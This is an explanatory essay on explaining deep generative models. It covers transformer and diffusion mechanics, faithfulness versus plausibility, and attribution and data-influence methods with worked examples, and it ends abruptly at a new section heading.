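# Explaining deep generative models: what explanations can and cannot certify about their decisions

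## What generative models compute and what it would take to certify a decision

A deep generative model is a neural network trained on a large body of examples to produce new material of the same general kind, such as text, images, sound, video or computer code. The image generator DALL-E and the language models behind ChatGPT are familiar examples. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the trained network turns a request into an output. Those rules, to the extent that they exist, are contained in billions of numerical parameters that few people can read.

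Explainable AI is the field that tries to help people understand what AI systems do. Much of its work produces post-hoc explanations, which are explanations of trained models that were not designed to be explainable. Researchers developed most of the field's methods for classifiers, which assign each input a label from a fixed set. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review of 63 articles, found that many attempts to explain generative models adapt these methods without a shared theory of how generation differs from classification. How well the adapted methods work depends on what generative models compute.

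### From prompt to token

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or symbols. Given a sequence of them, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next place. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such terms,

$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(w_k\mid w_{<k}),$$

where $w_k$ is the token in place $k$ and $w_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Generation consists of filling one place after another.

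Nearly all current language models compute these probabilities with an architecture called the transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the version that GPT-style models use. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a learned table (the embedding). That vector starts a running total. Every layer adds two terms to it, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block, and after the last layer a final matrix converts the total into one score per vocabulary token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this compactly:

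$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},\qquad p(\text{next token})=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running total after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the final matrix. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so they add up to one.

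Information passes from one position to another only in the attention blocks. For position $i$, each of a block's several "heads" computes a share for every position $j$ up to and including $i$,

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned transformations of the vectors at the two positions and $d$ is their length. These shares are the attention weights. The head then transforms the vectors at all those positions, multiplies each by its share and adds them up. A large weight on a vector that the transformation has made small contributes little, which is one reason why researchers dispute attention weights as explanations. The feed-forward block works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The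 numbers that arise along the way, in either kind of block, are the model's activations.

Because every block only adds to the total, one can split the final scores into a direct contribution from each head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding, as Ferrando and colleagues show. The split is exact if one treats the rescaling as fixed. It is an incomplete account of causes, since a head in layer 3 also changes what every later layer receives.

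The network computes only the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A separate routine, the sampler, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and passes the longer sequence back to the network. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes the usual ways to control the draw. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a temperature near zero concentrates it on the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p.

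Each token a model generates becomes input for the tokens after it, so developers often have a model write intermediate steps before its final answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats such a chain of thought as one form of explanation, alongside highlighted input words and free-text rationales. These steps can affect the answer, though they may not have done so in a given case. A self-explanation (a model's own statement of why it gave an output) written after the answer cannot have affected it, but asking for one can affect the answer, because the request is part of the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that asking a model to explain itself changes how accurate its predictions are.

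### From noise to image

Many image generators use a different procedure, diffusion. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, sets out a prominent version. In training, one takes an image $x_0$ and adds a little random noise $T$ times over:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal N\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big).$$

Each step slightly fades the previous image and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$ to every part of it, until the result looks like pure noise. The network learns to undo these steps. To generate an image, the system starts from fresh noise and applies the learned reversal repeatedly. That alone would produce an image resembling the training data, but the user couldn't control which one. Text-to-image systems therefore convert the prompt into a vector and give it to the denoising network as another input.

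A language model generates its output one token at a time, so an investigator can at least identify the step at which it produced "yes" rather than "no". But a diffusion model revises the whole image at every denoising step, and there may be no single step at which an object such as a cat appeared.

### What there is to explain

People ask "why?" about a single token, a whole answer, an image or one feature of it, or an action, and each of these can count as a decision. A model's output leads to an action when the software around the model executes it. In the systems that Schneider describes, a controlling program reads the output and runs a web search or calls another tool based on it, and some models output sequences of actions directly.

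Schneider contrasts generation with classification, where the output is a single decision, often just one bit. A generated artifact can contain millions of bits and involves a separate decision for each of its aspects, such as tone, content, style, or the placement of an object. Nobody can take in the reasons for all of these decisions, so an explanation has to address a chosen property of the output.

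Choosing the property is hard because generative models have no fixed set of labels. A classifier might output either "heart disease" or "no heart disease", but the alternatives to a generated paragraph are all other paragraphs, including paraphrases of the same one. If a change in the prompt turns "no sign of heart disease" into "heart disease is unlikely", the decision is arguably the same even though the tokens have changed. Someone must supply a rule for sorting texts into decisions, and the result of any later test depends partly on that rule.

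The same prompt can produce different outputs because the sampler draws at random, and outputs can still vary when the temperature is set to zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size and found that the most likely token sometimes differed between them. Higher numerical precision removed nearly all of the variation in accuracy. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding affects the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that this order often depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap their ranking.

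*Explainable Generative AI* concludes from properties like these that the central question should be which probabilistic mechanisms shaped the outcome, rather than which input features caused a decision. That may be right for a researcher studying a model in general. But a patient who has received a particular answer still wants to know why the model gave it, and that question makes sense if we handle the random draws carefully.

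Chatzi and colleagues show how. In their example a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out how the text would have continued after "purple", it is not enough to swap the word and run the model again, since the second run differs from the first in its random draws as well as in the word. Their sampler gives each candidate token $t$ a random number $U_t$ from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution and picks

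$$\operatorname*{argmax}_t\ \{\log D_t+U_t\},$$

where $D_t$ is the token's probability. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling, but now one can keep the numbers $U_t$, change the input and see which token wins. If token A had probability 0.6 against 0.4 for B and won, it will win again after a change that raises it to 0.7. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the idea to texts that already exist, by recovering noise that would have produced them.

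Samplers with exactly the same probabilities can differ in whether a hypothetical change would have altered a given output. A claim that *this* output would have changed therefore depends partly on the sampler's design, while a claim that the output's probability would have fallen does not.

### Plausible and faithful

A doctor may find a model's reason for a diagnosis convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached that diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, though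 it would convince nobody. Asking people which words *they* would rely on, and presenting their answer as the explanation, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation with no information about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also use a hypothetical case to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. A system highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look sensible and make better decisions as a result, but every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell by looking whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

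The field has no agreed definition of faithfulness to test against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing.

The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two identically behaving models differently, and an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a list of rules, is unfaithful where its predictions differ from the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by entirely different steps, and nobody would want the same explanation for all of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model's outputs vary from run to run. Comparing probabilities over many runs instead of single outputs addresses this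 second objection, but not the first, because even perfect knowledge of a model's behaviour does not determine the procedure that produced it.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives very different explanations for near-identical inputs with the same output is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof might require checking every possible input. The assumption's weakness is that it depends on what counts as similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that removing a comma can change a language model's output, so two prompts that readers would consider the same may not be similar for the model.

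Heat maps, which colour the input words by importance, rest on the *linearity assumption* that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Independence is false for a phrase like "not good". Researchers test heat maps by erasure, expecting the output to change when they delete the top-ranked words and to stay the same when they delete the bottom-ranked ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models sometimes still predict the sentiment of a text after every word that expressed it has been removed, apparently from what they learned in training. They treat this as evidence against erasure tests, but grant that it is also evidence against any explanation that ranked the deleted words as important.

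Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such tests somewhere, because an explanation only approximates the model and will differ from its behaviour on some input. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of the degree of faithfulness instead, either for a given model and task or for a region of inputs, which may be as small as a single input. A person affected by one decision needs a measure for that input or its near neighbours, because a good average over a benchmark doesn't show whether the explanation of that decision is faithful.

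### Two patients and five claims

People usually consult an explanation to answer a specific question, such as whether age mattered or whether the next patient will get the same answer, rather than to learn that the explanation is "faithful to degree 0.8". Certifying such a specific claim means giving evidence that would probably be absent if the claim were false, or certainly absent in the case of a proof. A fluent reason that the model would have written anyway certifies nothing, even if it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of tools that describe a model's internal states in ordinary language, similarly requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it is not evidence about the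 model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease and answers differently, though their records differ only in age. One of the paper's prompts describes a man between 40 and 50 with non-cardiac chest pain, normal blood sugar, a normal resting ECG, no chest pain brought on by exercise, a flat ST segment (a part of the ECG trace), normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. Suppose the model answers "no" for this man and "yes" for a man in his sixties with an otherwise identical record. Suppose also that it explains the "no" by citing the normal ECG, cholesterol and blood pressure, without mentioning age. This example involves five kinds of claim.

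| Kind of claim | What it asserts | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changing this input would have changed this output | In his sixties, the same man would have received a "yes" |
| Prediction | How the model behaves on similar inputs | Other men with these normal readings will also get a "no" |
| Absence | A given factor played no part in the output | Age played no part |
| Process | The model reached the output by a stated procedure | It checked the readings, found them normal and concluded "no" |
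| Guarantee | Something holds for every input in a stated set | Every man with these readings gets a "no", whatever his age |

The second record is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that shows whether the output changes, and it bears most directly on the influence claim. But one run on each record is weak evidence. If the model answered "yes" 60 per cent of the time for both men, two independent runs would disagree 48 per cent of the time even though age made no difference. Ten runs on each record, all "no" for the younger man and all "yes" for the older, would settle that doubt, since a model equally likely to answer "yes" for either man would produce this pattern less than once in a million attempts. Writing the same age in different ways would be a further control, because a model that reacts to commas may also be reacting to the digits rather than the age.

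Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they test stated reasons this way. The prediction claim fails for the older man, because an observer who trusted the stated reason would have expected a second "no". The reason might still predict the model's answer well when cholesterol rises, so its failure for age does not make it worthless.

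The model's stated reason omits age, and a reader infers that age played no part. Lyu and colleagues list completeness, the coverage of all relevant factors, as a principle separate from faithfulness. By that standard the reason is incomplete rather than false, since the normal readings may have decided the answer given that the man was under 50. Mayne and colleagues take the stricter view that a faithful explanation should mention the influence of age. On either view, if repeated runs confirm the difference between the two men's answers, they refute the claim that age played no part. Certifying such a claim is far harder, because age could have mattered even if both men had received a "no". It might have shifted the probability without changing the answer, or it might have been one of two factors each sufficient alone, so that changing only age altered nothing.

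For the process claim, the two answers show that the stated procedure cannot be the whole procedure, but they do not reveal the real one. The model might first compare age with a threshold, or it might add up risk points, some of them for age. Both procedures would give "no" and then "yes", so, as in the sorting problem, the answers cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires testing many more inputs and possibly using interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input, a written step or an activation, made to observe their effect.

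A single counterexample disproves the guarantee. In formal methods, a sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. The normal readings are not a sufficient reason for the "no" by this definition. Proving a guarantee requires covering every input the guarantee applies to. The record in the prompt has nine fields. If each could take four values, there would be 262,144 possible records, few enough to run them all with the wording and the sampler held fixed. If a doctor can describe the patient in free text, there are too many possible inputs to run them all.

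Researchers disagree about where evidence for claims like these should come from. Some compute attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Others use attention weights to infer what the model relied on. A third group treats the model's stated reasons as evidence about its decisions and checks them against its behaviour. Many researchers who study network internals hold that an explanation must describe the computation itself, and advocates of formal methods accept only a proof.

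## The view that measuring influence explains an output

People who explain outputs by attribution hold that a part of the input matters to the extent that changing it changes the output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) classes these explanations as local because they concern particular predictions, and contrasts them with research into a model's inner workings.

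The case for attribution, like the case for clinical trials, is that it can measure an effect without a theory of what produces it. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain long before anyone knew how, because they could compare people who took it with people who didn't. Likewise, someone can change one line of a prompt and run the model again without knowing how its layers work. Most attribution methods use only inputs and outputs, so they work for a transformer, a diffusion model or a commercial system whose owner keeps the weights secret. The evidence also comes from what the model does, so nobody has to trust the model's account of itself. A patient is likely to ask first what in the record made the difference, and attribution addresses that question.

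The difficulty is turning "made the difference" into a number. Several well-known methods do this, but they give different results even for a very simple model.

### One score, several attributions

Suppose a model computes the score

$$f = 2a + 3ab + 0c$$

from three features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Feature $a$ adds 2 points by itself, $a$ and $b$ together add another 3, and $c$ does nothing. With all three present the score is 5. The comparison case, which researchers call the baseline, has all three absent and a score of 0.

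Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to its baseline value. Removing $a$ takes the score from 5 to 0, removing $b$ takes it from 5 to 2, and removing $c$ leaves it at 5. The attributions are therefore (5, 3, 0). They add up to 8 although the score is only 5, because removing either $a$ or $b$ destroys the 3 points that the two produce together, and leave-one-out counts those points both times.

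The gradient measures how fast the score changes as one feature changes slightly. Here $\partial f/\partial a=2+3b=5$, $\partial f/\partial b=3a=3$ and $\partial f/\partial c=0$, so the result is again (5, 3, 0). The two methods agree because this score is linear in each feature separately, which is not true of a neural network. Computing gradients takes little compute, since a single backward pass yields all of them. But they describe only tiny changes, and a model that already assigns its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent may have gradients near zero for every word, including the decisive ones. Words also cannot change slightly as numbers can, so in a language model researchers take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding and reduce it to one score per token.

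Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example all three features rise together from 0 to 1, so each equals $t$ along the way. The attributions are $\int_0^1(2+3t)\,dt=3.5$ for $a$, $\int_0^1 3t\,dt=1.5$ for $b$, and 0 for $c$. They add up to 5, and for integrated gradients the sum always equals the difference between the score and the baseline score. Delaunay (2026) points out in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that the method requires access to weights and gradients, which commercial services don't provide.

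Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. One adds the features to the baseline one by one, notes how much each raises the score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders of arrival. With $M$ features, this comes to

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. If $a$ arrives before $b$, it adds 2 points, and if it arrives after $b$, it adds 5. Each happens in half of the orders, so $a$ gets 3.5. Feature $b$ adds nothing if it arrives first and 3 points if it arrives after $a$, so it gets 1.5. The result, (3.5, 1.5, 0), matches integrated gradients here, though the two can differ for other functions.

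Exact Shapley values require the score for every subset of features, and a prompt of 30 words has more than a billion subsets. The practical methods therefore take a sample. LIME, from 2016, deletes random sets of features, runs the model on each result and fits a linear model to the scores. Delaunay gives the version for text:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\phi}\ \sum_{n}\pi(z^{(n)})\Big(v(z^{(n)})-\phi_0-\phi^\top z^{(n)}\Big)^2+\alpha\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

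Here $z^{(n)}$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words sample $n$ keeps, and the weight $\pi$ is larger for samples closer to the original. The last term keeps the coefficients small. Without it, the result in our example depends on the weights. LIME gives (5, 3, 0) if nearly all the weight is on the original and its single deletions, and (3.5, 1.5, 0) if all eight subsets count equally. So the width of the neighbourhood, which a user may leave at its default setting, can determine which result LIME gives.

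SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression but weights a subset of size $|z|$ by

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

With these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values, exactly if one includes every subset and approximately if one samples.

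| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | How far the score falls if only this feature goes |
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | How fast the score changes with a small change in this feature |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | This feature's share of the score, as all features rise together |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | This feature's share of the score, averaged over orders of arrival |

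All of these numbers are correct, but a reader can easily mistake one for another. Someone who sees that $b$ has a Shapley value of 1.5 may expect removing $b$ to lower the score by 1.5, when it would actually lower it by 3. Leave-one-out is the direct evidence for a claim about a single feature's influence. Shapley values instead divide the 5 points among the features, splitting the joint 3 points equally between $a$ and $b$.

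Leave-one-out also has a serious weakness, which is that it gives two features a score of zero when either is sufficient alone. Delaunay tested how much this matters on decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. The prompt told the model to classify a routine hospital note as "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". These words have no bearing on medical urgency, so the correct attribution was known in advance.

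When there was one code word, every method ranked it first in every case where the model obeyed the rule. When there were two, either of which was sufficient, leave-one-out recovered 71 per cent of the code words, LIME 89 per cent and KernelSHAP all of them. With three, the figures were 64, 57 and 100 per cent. There were only 28 cases of each kind, but the failure of leave-one-out follows from the arithmetic. On invented triage notes, most of which contained only one or two clinical warning signs, leave-one-out was slightly better than KernelSHAP at picking out words from the sentences that described those signs.

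KernelSHAP succeeded only in finding the words. Delaunay notes that two code words get equal Shapley values whether the rule requires both or either one. This is an instance of a gap between attributions and behaviour that theorists have also proved in general terms. Telling the two rules apart requires a score for the pair that compares the effect of removing both words with the effects of removing each alone. On the log-odds scale, such scores identified the correct rule in all 28 two-word "either" cases and in 92 per cent of the "both" cases.

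All these methods depend on what "removing" a feature means. Deleting the patient's age from a medical record leaves the record incomplete, and the model may react to the gap instead of the age. Delaunay compared deleting words with replacing them by the placeholder "[MASK]". On one task, deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its answer by 0.66 on average, while replacing them lowered it by 0.58. Comparing the model's output for the patient's age with its output for a specific other age better answers a patient who wants to know whether age mattered, and makes the influence claim precise.

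### Attribution for generated text

To apply these methods to a language model, one has to choose a number for them to explain. For a whole answer $y$ that consists of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, a natural choice is its log-probability:

$$v(S)=\log p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(y_k\mid x_S,\,y_{<k}),$$

where $x_S$ is the prompt with only the parts in $S$ left in. The researcher feeds the original answer back to the model with each altered prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model generates nothing new, so the sampler's random draws play no part.

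This number depends on wording as well as meaning, so it also falls when an altered prompt only makes a paraphrase of the same decision more likely. For a yes-or-no decision, a better quantity to explain is the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the step where the model gives its answer. But if the model first wrote a chain of thought, holding that text fixed hides any influence the prompt had through it. For example, age might have affected the answer by changing the written steps, even if its direct effect on the final token was zero.

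An input's measured influence also depends on the scale used for the output. Delaunay describes a triage note with two warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds of an urgent classification from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an attribution based on probabilities would make that sign look almost irrelevant.

Many commercial systems return text without probabilities. A researcher can then generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how much it resembles the original answer. TokenSHAP, which Goldshmidt and Horovicz introduced in 2024, samples subsets of the prompt's tokens to estimate Shapley values for a model's responses. Generating an answer for every subset is slow. Delaunay estimates that a KernelSHAP explanation based on 512 altered inputs takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models and about 15 seconds on a general language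 model that returns the probabilities for one token. The same explanation would take between 4 and 41 minutes if the general model had to write a longer answer each time.

### A case from image editing

The master's thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2026) applies one such method, gSMILE, to both text and images. gSMILE is derived from LIME. For an image editor, it starts with a picture and an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". It deletes different words from the instruction, gives each shortened version to the editor with the same picture, and compares the results with the edit produced by the full instruction. Before the comparison, a separate vision network, DINOv2, converts the images to vectors so that the comparison reflects their content more than their individual pixels.

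The size of the change is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one set of points to turn it into another. Writing $x$ for the instruction and $\hat x_j$ for its $j$-th shortened version, the method computes

$$\Delta_j=W\big(\text{output}(x),\,\text{output}(\hat x_j)\big),\qquad w_j=\exp\!\big(-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2\big),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the distance in meaning between the two instructions and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $w_j$ declines. It then fits a linear model that predicts $\Delta_j$ from the words present in $\hat x_j$, with each case weighted by $w_j$. The coefficients become a heat map over the instruction. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) uses the same steps for text, with distances between distributions of answers.

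For the snow instruction, "snowing" had by far the strongest influence on the editor Instruct-Pix2Pix. The example images are good evidence of this influence, because versions of the instruction with "snowing" produced snow and versions without it did not. The heat map alone is weaker evidence, because its numbers measure how far the image moved in DINOv2's space but not what changed. A word that altered the lighting could score as highly as one that added snow. Scoring a chosen property, such as whether the image contains snow, would avoid this.

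The linear model described some editors much better than others. With 64 altered instructions, it accounted for 72 per cent of the weighted variance in the distances for Instruct-Pix2Pix, 62 per cent for Img2Img-Turbo and 13 per cent for Diffusers-Inpaint. For Instruct-Pix2Pix, the figure fell from 78 per cent with 32 altered instructions to 51 per cent with 256. Users can learn very little about an editor from a heat map when the figure is 13 per cent, so they should see the figure next to the colours.

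Dehghani also reports "accuracy", which compares the heat map with keywords the researcher had marked as relevant. Instruct-Pix2Pix scored 0.89 across ten instructions and Diffusers-Inpaint scored 0.44, where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. A low score may reflect a poor editing model rather than a poor explanation, because a faithful heat map should disagree with the keywords if the editing model doesn't follow its instructions.

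Editors and language models can also produce different outputs by chance. gSMILE therefore tests whether each distance is larger than random resampling would produce, and discards the altered instructions that fail the test. Discarding them also removes deletions that changed nothing from the regression, even though they are evidence that the deleted words didn't matter.

### Attribution to training examples

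An output depends on the training data as well as the prompt. Someone who asks why a model called a drug safe may want to know which training documents led it to say so. In principle, another leave-one-out experiment could answer this by removing a document, retraining the model and measuring the effect on the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this effect the gold standard and notes that retraining for every example is infeasible.

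Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Let $\ell(x^*;\theta)$ be the model's loss on an output of interest, where a low loss means that the model finds the output probable, and let $\theta$ be its parameters. For a training set of $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\ell(x^*;\theta_{-z})-\ell(x^*;\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(x^*;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

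The gradient on the right gives the direction in which example $z$ pushed the parameters during training. The gradient on the left gives the direction that most affects the output. If the two point the same way, the example made the output more probable, and removing it would raise the loss. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse adjusts for the parameters moving more easily in some directions than in others. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is far too large to compute, so every method for language models approximates it or leaves it out.

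In *Concept Influence* (2026), the target can be any behaviour expressible as a differentiable function of the parameters, not just the loss on one output. The same formula applies to a diffusion model if the log-probability of a text is replaced with the model's usual training loss, which is the error it makes when removing noise from an image.

Bidirectional gradient optimisation reverses the procedure. It trains the model slightly towards the generated output and, separately, slightly away from it, then checks which training examples' losses changed most.

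The usual test of such scores retrains the model on many random subsets of the data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the scores imply a linear prediction: the effect of a subset should be the sum of the scores of its members. If $\tau_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$ and $\theta_S$ are the parameters after training on subset $S$, the linear datamodelling score is

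$$\text{LDS}=\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\ \ell(x^*;\theta_S)\Big),$$

averaged over many outputs $x^*$. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the WikiText-2 training text, and the small language model GPT-2. In a second test it removes the highest-ranked passages, retrains, and compares the result with removing passages at random. Each of these retraining runs starts from the already trained GPT-2, so the test concerns passages from a short final stage of training and says little about the much larger body of text that GPT-2 learned from originally.

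A good score on random halves also does not establish whether one particular document was responsible for one output. Redundancy is a problem here, as it was with the code words, because removing one of two near-identical documents may change almost nothing. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that methods that add up individual scores over-count near-duplicates. Data Shapley divides credit fairly by averaging an example's effect over subsets of the training data, but it requires far more computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting documents both lower attribution performance, and improves results by scoring a document on its most influential tokens instead of averaging over all its tokens.

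Retraining takes so much compute that researchers often test attributions by their usefulness instead. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists hallucination detection, fact tracing and data selection among these tests. But attribution scores could help select good training data without measuring what caused any given output.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting training examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. For instance, a document might score highly for a question about drug safety because it shares the question's format, not because it mentions the drug. A high influence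 score is a good reason to examine a document, but it is poor evidence that the document caused the output until someone removes or changes the document and retrains the model.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Attributions could also support prediction claims, because someone who knows how much each feature contributes should be able to predict what the model will do on a new input. Selbæk and Hammer turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They used tabular data, such as medical measurements and the chemical properties of wines, and four kinds of black-box model, including neural networks and random forests.

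For each model, the researchers computed explanations on one part of the data. SHAP gives each feature a contribution for each case, so they grouped cases with similar values of a feature and averaged that feature's contributions to get a curve from feature value to effect. They did the same for LIME. Two other methods produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots show the model's average prediction when one sets a feature to each value in turn, and accumulated local effects add up the effects of small changes in a feature. The induced predictor takes one value from each curve and adds them. The researchers fitted only an overall level, so that any success would be due to the explanation.

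They first checked that the test responds to an explanation's content. On 13 real datasets, SHAP's predictor accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the black box's predictions on new cases, compared with 71 per cent for accumulated local effects, 70 per cent for partial dependence and 54 per cent for LIME. When they shuffled the values along each curve, all four predictors did worse than guessing the black box's average prediction.

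They also used the AUC to measure how well each predictor ranked real outcomes in the classification tasks. The AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Predictor | AUC on real outcomes |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four models) | 0.917 |
| Interpretable spline model, fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
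| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model on the raw features | 0.883 |
| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count against Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. In their view, a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still get explanations that convey nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model does. But the table measures how well each predictor ranks real outcomes, and two predictors can do this equally well while disagreeing about many individual cases. A patient needs an explanation that matches what the black box did, and SHAP's predictor missed a fifth of the variance in the black box's predictions. The spline model is a sum of curves, so its curves reproduce its predictions exactly, and choosing it over the black box lowers AUC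 by 0.017.

Most of what the explanations leave out is interaction between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are statistically independent, adding up a model's partial dependence curves gives the additive summary that is most accurate on average. For the score $2a+3ab$, with $a$ and $b$ independent and each present half the time, that summary is $3.5a+1.5b-0.75$. It captures 87 per cent of the variance but predicts 4.25 where the true score is 5. The proof does not hold when features depend on each other. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on the synthetic datasets with independent features, but better in 12 of 13 cases on the real datasets.

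The words of a prompt depend on each other far more than the columns of most tables do, and their effects often combine. The study therefore doesn't show how well attributions predict a language model's behaviour. Researchers could run the same test on a language model by computing attributions on some prompts, using them to predict the model's answers to others, and counting the errors.

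## Whether an attribution settles how the model behaves

Selbæk and Hammer predicted much of a black box's behaviour from SHAP values, but they had values for many cases. Someone asking about a single decision usually has one attribution score per feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, such a score may be no better than random guessing for predicting whether increasing the feature would raise the model's output. A loan applicant who learns that her credit score contributed +0.2 to her probability of approval therefore can't conclude from this that a higher credit score would help.

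### One score, two opposite models

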